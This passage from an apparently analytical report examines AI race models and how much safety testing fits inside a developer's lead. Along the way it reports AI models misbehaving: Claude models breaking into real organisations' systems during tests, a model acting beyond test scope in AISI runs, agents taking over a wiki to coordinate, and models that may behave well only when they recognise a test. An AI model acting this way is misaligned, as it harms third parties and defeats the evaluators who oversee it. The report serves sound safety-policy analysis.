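
V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

This threshold doesn't depend on D. But the leader expects to come out ahead overall only if V exceeds a different threshold,

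V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

When V lies between the two, each developer deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more by letting its rival deploy first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

In Tan's model, a developer that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid war.

Two of the paper's printed formulas are wrong. The suicide region exists when D > S × I/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), so if the follower gets nothing, any danger creates one. Tan's version of this condition includes V, which can't matter when comparing two fixed thresholds. The region's size is V_S − V_P, which grows with D, as Tan concludes. Tan gives the size as V_P − V_S, which is negative and falls as D rises.

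The next table shows the thresholds when I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10.

| Follower's share (S) | Developers race above (V_P) | Leader expects a gain above (V_S) | Size of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 | 1.8 |

Raising the follower's share from 0 to 45 percent increases V_P from 2 to 20, so the developers wait until the prize is ten times as large. Most of the increase comes as the shares approach equality. A share of 20 percent barely delays the race, and it makes the suicide region slightly wider because the leader's prize is smaller. When the follower gets 5/11 of the prize, the thresholds meet at 22, which is also the value at which the two developers together expect to break even.

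Cheap catching up should raise S. Tan's model can't show this directly, because the follower never enters the market later and never pays I. But S can stand in for the length of the lead. Suppose the follower catches up after ℓ years and from then on gets half the income, which shrinks at a rate δ. With an interest rate of r, the follower's share of the total value is

S = ½ × e^(−(r+δ)ℓ).

The table below uses r = 0.1 and δ = 1.1, the low end of the earlier estimates for a model's dollar revenue. It is an original calculation and ignores the follower's own costs.

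| Lead | Follower's share | Developers race above (V_P) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15% | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 27% | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 37% | 7.7 |

A shorter lead weakens the urge to be first. But even with a three-month lead, the developers would race at values far below about 19, the value at which the leader could expect a gain.

### Sharing the prize or paying for the damage

One of the two ways Tan proposes to close the suicide region is a windfall clause, a binding promise to share the profits of AGI, which would raise S. In the example, the follower would need 5/11 of the prize, or about 45 percent.

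The other is liability that falls only on the leader. If the leader must pay an extra P when its AI proves unsafe, and the follower gets no share of the prize, the threshold for racing becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π. In the example, the threshold reaches 22 when P is 20, which is 2D. The required P is also 2D in general, because each of the two developers loses D in a catastrophe.

Tan concedes that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that society would survive. A smaller liability still makes the developers wait for a larger prize.

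Tan wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong, but in the formula they lose the money only if something does. If developers were certain to lose the deposit when they deployed without a certificate, a deposit of 10 would have the same effect in the example as a liability of 20.

Even full liability doesn't remove the fear that drives the race. At V = 22, the leader still expects to lose 5 units after liability, and it deploys anyway because it would also lose 5 by following. The liability only ensures that this happens when the AI is valuable enough for the two developers together to break even.

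Liability can also be too strict for some purposes. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a contest between attackers and defenders and finds that partial liability can be best. Stricter liability encourages more defence, but attackers who expect a weakness to be repaired will hurry to exploit it.

### What if the rival might hold back?

In Tan's model, the danger cancels out only because the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Suppose S is 0 and V is 5 in the example. Leading is worth −3.5 and following −5, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A developer that expects its rival to deploy should go first, but one that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, because a larger one makes leading worse but doesn't change the payoff from mutual restraint.

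Tan leaves out mutual restraint on the grounds that the race is already under way. A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts before the race begins. In it, cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

Tan also assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment. The developers in the model therefore cannot consider whether another year of research would be worth the wait.

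The danger also fails to cancel out if developers disagree about who is safer. With no share for the follower, a developer that trusts itself more than its rival will race once V exceeds

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

In the example, a developer that gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and its rival 45 percent will race when the AI's commercial value is 1 instead of 2. If it gives its rival only 40 percent, it will deploy an AI with no commercial value just to deploy first. A larger potential catastrophe then makes the developer hurry. Each developer can believe it is the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

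### Stopping together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study why such an agreement is hard to reach.

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the chance of this depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

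A firm considering another step compares the percentage increase in its profit with the added chance of disaster. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

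One of their examples shows how much competition for customers can matter. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their technology, both limits are at 1.0 units of progress. If a lead of one unit instead gives a firm 73 percent of the market, the lower limit rises to 1.9 and the upper to 3.5. By an original calculation from the same figures, the chance of disaster along the way is 22 percent at 1.0 units, 44 percent at 1.9 and 78 percent at 3.5.

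Secrecy can push the firms past the upper limit. A firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out and stops as well. If detection is slow enough, both firms may refuse ever to stop, which would make disaster certain. If detection is fast, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat too far. In that case, halving the average detection delay roughly halves the maximum expected overshoot.

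Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops.
- With medium trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk, so two firms that are both willing to stop will probably do so.

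In the paper's numerical example, firms need little trust in each other to stop. If the unit of time is a year and a stop goes unnoticed for an average of two years, trust is low only when a firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9 percent, and high when it thinks the chance is above about 17 percent. But the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Firms can need more trust to stop when the technology is less dangerous. By this report's own calculation, if the chance of disaster falls to 45 percent, the firms never stop unless each thinks there is at least a 38 percent chance that its rival is willing to.

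Faster detection doesn't always help either. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can agree to stop together if detection takes about three years on average. If it takes one year, they can't, because each is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because the rival will follow soon enough.

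This model explains why a race continues better than it explains how a developer would use a lead. In the model, no firm starts ahead, extra time never makes the technology safer, and stopping is permanent, so a developer can't pause for three months of safety work and then resume.

### Letting a rival take the risk

A developer can also hold back for a selfish reason, to see what happens to someone else's product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it privately first. Because the firms use similar methods, if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

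Suppose private tests are perfect and the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. An unsafe product costs its firm as much in liability as a safe one earns in one period. Releasing without testing then loses money on average in the first period, so the firms would jointly do best to test first.

Whether competitors spend a lead on safety depends on the market share that the second firm to enter can expect. By an original calculation from the paper's formulas, both firms release immediately if that share is less than 28 percent, and both wait if it is more than 39 percent. Between those thresholds, each firm releases immediately only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

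Competitors are more likely to race when their technologies are similar. A head start is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival will leave the market anyway, and similar products are more likely to both be safe.

When private tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. Suppose tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, there is a 60 percent chance that the products are unsafe, and the follower would get 40 percent of the market. The firms would earn more in total if one released its product and the other learned from it. But each prefers to be the one that learns, so neither releases. If the follower would get only 20 percent, both release immediately.

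This reluctance is bad for the firms but may be good for everyone else. If an unsafe product would greatly harm society and both periods matter about equally, it is best that neither firm releases before testing.

Choi and colleagues also derive a liability rule. If customers gain C for every dollar the firm earns and the harm to society is D, the firm should pay D/(1 + C). For example, if customers gain twice as much as the firm does, the firm should pay a third of the harm. It receives only a third of the benefits, so full liability would make it too cautious.

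Tan's figure of 2D is much higher because the leader in Tan's model is harder to deter. It gets all the benefits, and its own losses from a catastrophe don't deter it because it expects them anyway. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that doesn't release an unsafe product pays nothing, so even modest liability discourages releasing one. Their rule still doesn't stop a race, because it doesn't reduce the advantage of being first.

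The model applies only to harms from unsafe products that firms can withdraw. A firm can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### If better models are also safer

Fudenberg and Koh assume that more advanced technology is more dangerous, whereas Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, assumes that AI models become more valuable and less harmful the longer developers work on them before release. Two developers compete, and the first to release gets a fixed share of the market, no matter how long the second takes.

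In Qi's numerical example, with an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a monopolist releases after 29 months, while the socially optimal time is 32 months. If two developers compete and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, the first release comes after less than five months. If the first to release gets only 60 percent, it comes after almost nine months, according to a calculation made for this report.

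The paper is preliminary and has some problems. Qi concludes that both developers release at the same early date, but an earlier result in the paper rules that out. The equations instead imply that one developer releases early and the other waits until the monopolist's date.

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period makes released models worse, because developers who can't change their models during the wait will finish them earlier to keep the same release date. This doesn't follow from the paper's own profit formula. A wait of fixed length reduces every developer's profit by the same percentage, whether it leads or follows, so it doesn't change the best time to finish. The models would come out later but be no worse, and they would be safer only if someone used the wait to find and fix problems.

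### Two effects of cheap catching up

When rivals can catch up cheaply, being first is less valuable, which should make a leader more careful. But the leader also has less room to be careful, because its rivals are closer and more of them can compete.

Qi's model can show both effects. With one follower that gets 30 percent of the market, the first release comes after 4.6 months. If cheaper catching up raises the follower's share to 40 percent, the wait grows to 8.6 months. But if cheaper catching up also brings in a second follower and the two split that 40 percent, the wait is only 3.4 months, because each would get less by following and is more tempted to release first. These figures are original calculations from Qi's formulas, and the three-developer result is less certain because standard results for two firms don't always extend to more.

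In the 2016 model, a leader can maintain a safety level of up to d/e, and cheap catching up can reduce both d and e. If the leader's lead falls from six months to three and safety work takes a fixed number of weeks, d halves. Losing also matters less, because a follower that arrives after three months earns 59 percent as much as the leader, compared with 38 percent after six, so e falls from 0.62 to 0.41. The highest safety level the leader can maintain therefore falls by about a quarter, whereas it would halve if e stayed the same.

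The result is different if safety work mainly uses computing power. If the lead is shorter only because both developers progress faster, the capability gap d stays the same, and the lower value of e lets the leader raise its safety level by about 50 percent, up to the maximum of 1.

Cheap computing can speed up automated safety tests, but it does little for safety work that depends on people, such as an outside review or a slow trial with real users. A leader with a shorter lead is therefore most likely to cut reviews and trials like these.

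### Why the models disagree

In all of these models, a greater reward for being first tends to make developers take more risks. The models differ on several other questions, mostly because of a few assumptions.

| Question | Answers | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does a bigger catastrophe make developers more careful? | No: Tan. Yes: Fudenberg and Koh | Tan's rival will deploy anyway. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can persuade its rival to stop. |
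| Does taking longer make the technology safer? | Yes: Qi. No: Fudenberg and Koh | Qi's developers improve one model before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep moving towards more dangerous technology. |
| Can developers wait too long for their own good? | No: Tan. Yes: Choi and colleagues | Choi and colleagues let a firm learn from its rival's release. In Tan's model, a follower learns nothing useful. |
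| Does knowing more about rivals help? | Sometimes: Emery and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh | It depends on how close the rivals are, how much luck matters and how far they trust each other. |
| Is it dangerous for a laggard to catch up? | Sometimes: Stafford and colleagues | A laggard that was already gambling may become more careful. One that had given up may start to take risks. |

The first question matters most to a leader deciding how to use its time. Tan's pessimistic answer fits best if the rivals are secretive and either could deploy at any moment, and less well if the leader knows that its rival needs at least six more months. Tan accepts this, and argues that reliable monitoring would let a leader ignore the competition and concentrate on safety while its rival was far behind. But monitoring could also set off a final sprint, because a laggard that saw the leader about to finish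 might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

The models also rest on different assumptions about what is best for society. Tan gives the status quo a value of zero, so society loses nothing while developers wait. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2016 model, has since questioned that kind of assumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Bostrom finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. The answer could be very different if future generations also count, since they would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a delay.

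## How much safety evaluation fits inside a lead, and what would make room for more?

A developer that is four months ahead can't spend four months on extra testing unless it is willing to let its closest rival draw level. Its evaluation window is

L − m,

where L is its lead over the nearest rival that doesn't follow the same testing rule, and m is the margin it refuses to give up. If the developer tests alone, its closest rival sets L.

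Developers don't publish m, but Anthropic's doesn't seem to be zero. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints about the company, including one about its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Critics also object that, in version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the comment better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

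Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead helps with safety. He says a leading company that adopts a safety practice puts pressure on others to copy it, partly because people choose employers for such practices. He adds that a company that isn't in front can also do this, but with less effect. By this account, a leader could get by with a small margin.

### Spending a four-month lead

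Suppose a leader with a four-month lead adds two months of testing to each generation of models, while its rival adds none. The leader doesn't train the next model until it has finished testing the last. The first round of tests cuts its lead to two months, and the second cuts it to nothing. If it wants to keep a one-month lead, it has time for only half of the second round.

If the leader instead trains its next model while it tests the last one, the delays don't accumulate. Each model comes out two months later than it could have, and the leader stays two months ahead. But the leader has to commit to a successor before it knows what is wrong with the current model.

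A leader that delays training recovers some of the lost time, because the next run starts with better methods. Suppose the run would have taken four months, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A two-month delay then cuts the computing needed by 17 percent, so the run ends 1.3 months late instead of two. The table extends this original calculation over three generations.

| Lead after testing | If every delay counts in full | If later runs use better methods |
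|---|---|---|
| The first model | 2 months | 2 months |
| The second model | None | 0.7 months |
| The third model | 2 months behind | 0.3 months behind |

The lead now lasts for almost three generations instead of two. The first round of testing still shortens the lead by the full two months, because the leader has already trained that model. The calculation also assumes that research continues at full speed during testing. If the leader's researchers rely on AI and can't use their newest model until the tests are over, methods will improve more slowly and the leader will recover less of the time spent testing.

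Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining by six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By the earlier calculation, it set Anthropic back about four weeks.

A pause could shorten a company's lead by much less than the length of the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland wants AI development to slow down, so he sees the short delay as a weakness, but it would appeal to a company worried about its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic got six weeks for security work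 and gave up a few days of its lead.

### How long do evaluations take?

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released the model (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved it for the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

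Broader assessments take longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

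Governments can evaluate models faster if they accept less precise results. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it. But as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the model's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error.

Incidents can take even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the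 fourth case, from January.

AISI found other problems when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

The table gives the calendar time for each case. That probably includes some time for writing and review, so a determined evaluator could finish faster.

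| Evaluation or discovery | Time |
|---|---|
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3, from launch to publication | 1 week |
| METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's assessment of the AISI incident, after AISI's report | 11 weeks |
| METR's four-company assessment, from start to publication | 13 weeks |
| METR's review of automated research, from the date it covers | 16 weeks |
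| Anthropic's discovery of the January incident | About 7 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be within weeks of each other, so only the first two would fit inside the lead of whichever is ahead. Closed models lead open-weight ones in general ability by six to ten months, and most of the others would fit inside that lead.

Public knowledge can lag even further behind. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public in September. More time for testing wouldn't have made it public sooner, because the company already knew.

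### Problems that more time won't solve

Some evaluations would improve with more time. METR (2026) ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. But METR mostly lacked tasks that were hard enough, and evaluators can prepare those before the next model exists, so that work needn't use up any of a developer's lead.

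More effort also improved the search for incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity, and published this result on 9 September, within weeks of finding the fourth case. The January incident had stayed hidden for so long because nobody had looked in the right place, and a longer wait before release wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

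It is much harder to tell whether a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued in August that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

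Running the same tests for another month would do little to reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because such a model could pass any number of times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. She says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

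Better access might help more than extra time. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the November review of automated research, METR saw extensive non-public data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but, even with that access, could conclude only that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

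Tests of ability also become less informative as models improve. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy by February 2026. The company judged what its model could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees. This is worrying because limited ability was METR's main reason for thinking the risk from misalignment was low. Each new generation of models weakens that reason, and the alignment tests aren't yet good enough to replace it.

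Extra months are therefore most valuable if researchers use them to invent better tests. Longer testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-ins show, so researchers have to spend some of the time isolating the models properly.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests assessing a whole company periodically instead of testing each model when it comes out. The assessment then doesn't have to fit between the end of training and release. But the company may learn of problems with a model it already uses every day, and it must be willing to act on them.

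### Waiting together

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a mandatory waiting period for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use such a model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent a loop in which AI systems build their own successors without people understanding the result. The developer could still sell the model during the waiting period.

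Lifland modelled applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027. The median estimates, which come from wide ranges, are that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because each model starts helping to build the next one later, and these delays add up.

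Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version by itself. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether. He argues that even if six more generations separated today's models from the dangerous ones, 14 days for each would come to only 12 weeks.

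He is right that two weeks is very short, but a company whose closest rival is only weeks behind can't offer much more by itself. Under a shared rule, L becomes the lead over the nearest developer outside the rule. The table assumes that the leader insists on a one-month margin.

| Who follows the rule | Nearest developer outside it | Lead over that developer | Evaluation window |
|---|---|---|---|
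| The leader alone | The other top American developer | Weeks | Almost none |
| All leading American developers | A Chinese developer of open-weight models | 6 to 10 months in general ability, 4 to 7 in cyber | 5 to 9 months, or 3 to 6 for cyber |
| Leading American and Chinese developers | A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget | About 22 months | About 21 months |

The last row is only an illustration. It uses the earlier formula for how long a poorer developer takes to afford a capability when costs fall 13-fold a year.

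In the second row, Anthropic and OpenAI have months for testing even though neither leads the other by more than weeks. If a shared rule makes both wait, neither loses ground to the other, and the time comes out of their common lead over everyone else.

The lead over outside developers still limits the total time available for testing. If tests delay every leading American developer by two months per generation and outside developers keep up their pace, a lead of five to nine months leaves room for two to four full rounds. The waiting period that Amodei proposed would fit, since Lifland estimates that it would use up at most about five months in total. If the effect is proportional, a six-month waiting period would use up about ten months, more than the whole lead.

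Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The measured leads are far too short to allow years of delay without such an agreement, whether or not he is right about how long safety research will take.

Outsiders might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. Suppose half of an outsider's progress comes from copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs. A two-month delay by the leaders would then shorten their lead by only about one month. Nobody has measured this share, and it would probably be smaller under Amodei's rule, since developers could keep selling new models that outsiders can learn from.

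### Watching rivals

Developers would have to trust each other to follow a shared rule, which is one reason to monitor them. Monitoring can also reduce m, because a leader that might be wrong by two months about its rival's progress has to keep about two months in reserve. With reliable information, it could spend much of that time on testing. In the theoretical models, however, knowing that a rival is close can make developers hurry.

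Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic has started to do this. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little of what evaluators learn may reach the public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers.

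Evidence of how fast a company is progressing often reveals its methods. Publishing that evidence could shorten the leader's lead, but if it is withheld, everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. To verify a waiting period, a trusted evaluator might only need to confirm when a company finished training a model and when it began using that model for research, which would reveal much less than a full account of its methods.

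### Giving defenders a head start

A leader can also use its lead to prepare others for what is coming. In cybersecurity, it can give a new model first to the people who repair software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with the previous model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a race between defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a repair, which users take time to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can also study the repair, once it is out, to find the flaw. The developer chooses how long to let defenders use the new model before releasing it to everyone.

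In each one-week round, each side attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimate these chances from benchmark results and other published evidence. The next table shows this report's own calculation, based on those estimates, of the average time each side needs for a single flaw. The calculation leaves out the attacker's option of studying the repair.

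| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender sends out a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both attackers and defenders makes both faster, but attackers gain more because the model improved most at finding and exploiting flaws. If only defenders have it, the fix usually goes out before the attack. Landolt and colleagues conclude that giving defenders early access is better than either releasing the model publicly right away or withholding it from everyone.

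In Landolt and colleagues' main example, which involves two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, and attacks become about a fifth less frequent than with immediate public release. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Both figures depend on how much delaying public release costs the developer, and they had to choose a value for this because no public data exist. The general result is more robust, since some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, depending on the model.

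They leave out competition between developers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities, was available about 19 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A 12-week head start would have fitted within that time, but a 24-week one would have ended about five weeks early, whatever Anthropic decided.

Early access doesn't lengthen a lead, but defenders can benefit more from the same lead by installing repairs faster. In the model, a repair is assumed to take nine weeks to reach all users, based on industry data. If repairs reached everyone in about two weeks, attackers would gain nothing by studying them. Software companies and their customers can work on speeding up installation without any AI developer slowing down.

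### Holding followers back

The remaining measures make L larger by making it harder for followers to catch up.

If someone steals the leader's weights, the leader immediately loses its lead over the thief. Suppose a six-week pause for security work sets the leader back four weeks, and the leader is eight months ahead of the developer most likely to steal its weights. By this report's own calculation, the pause saves as much of that lead, on average, as it uses up if it reduces the chance of theft by about 12 percentage points. If Lifland is right that such a pause sets the leader back only two or three days, a reduction of about one point is enough.

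Limits on distillation would force followers to do more of their own training. If training on a leader's outputs cuts the computing a follower needs by two-thirds, stopping it completely would add about five months to the lead, assuming costs fall 13-fold a year. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a leader can block accounts that collect outputs on a large scale but can't easily tell a careful competitor from an ordinary customer.

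By the same formula, export controls that halved a follower's computing power would add a little over three months to the lead. Amodei supports three bills to tighten these controls (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Tighter controls would delay Chinese developers without requiring their consent, but they might make China less willing to accept a common rule, and such a rule could provide much more time.

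Leaders might not use a longer lead for testing, so the case for holding followers back is much stronger if a rule also requires leaders to use some of the extra time for safety.

### Who would the rules favour?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it harder for smaller companies to compete.

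The charge is strongest against export controls and limits on distillation, which would protect Anthropic's revenue whether or not they made anyone safer. Compulsory audits could also favour large companies, which can afford them more easily. A leaked Anthropic draft bill gives critics another reason for suspicion. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models.

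The waiting period is harder to see as regulatory capture, because it would delay the leading companies but not a follower with less capable models. In the November essay, Amodei also said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Applying the rules only to developers whose models advance the frontier would be a sensible way to limit capture.

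But a rule that binds only the leaders lets followers catch up and win over customers who dislike the delays. The American licensing order of June 2026 was an extreme case, because it applied only to Anthropic.

Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways of slowing China down. The measured leads support his claim for a delay of a few months. They support it less for cyber abilities, where the lead over open-weight models is shortest and a follower can do harm without overtaking anyone.

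The exemption should probably end when a follower gets close to the frontier. Otherwise each round of waiting would bring an exempt developer closer to it, until the rule protected nobody. American law could easily set this limit for an American company, but it would have no effect on a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

### What governments have agreed so far

No shared waiting period exists yet. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors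 could later check whether companies observed a waiting period, but the deadlines announced so far don't require one.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it doesn't commit either to wait. For now, if American developers wait together, the time has to come out of their lead over Chinese developers.
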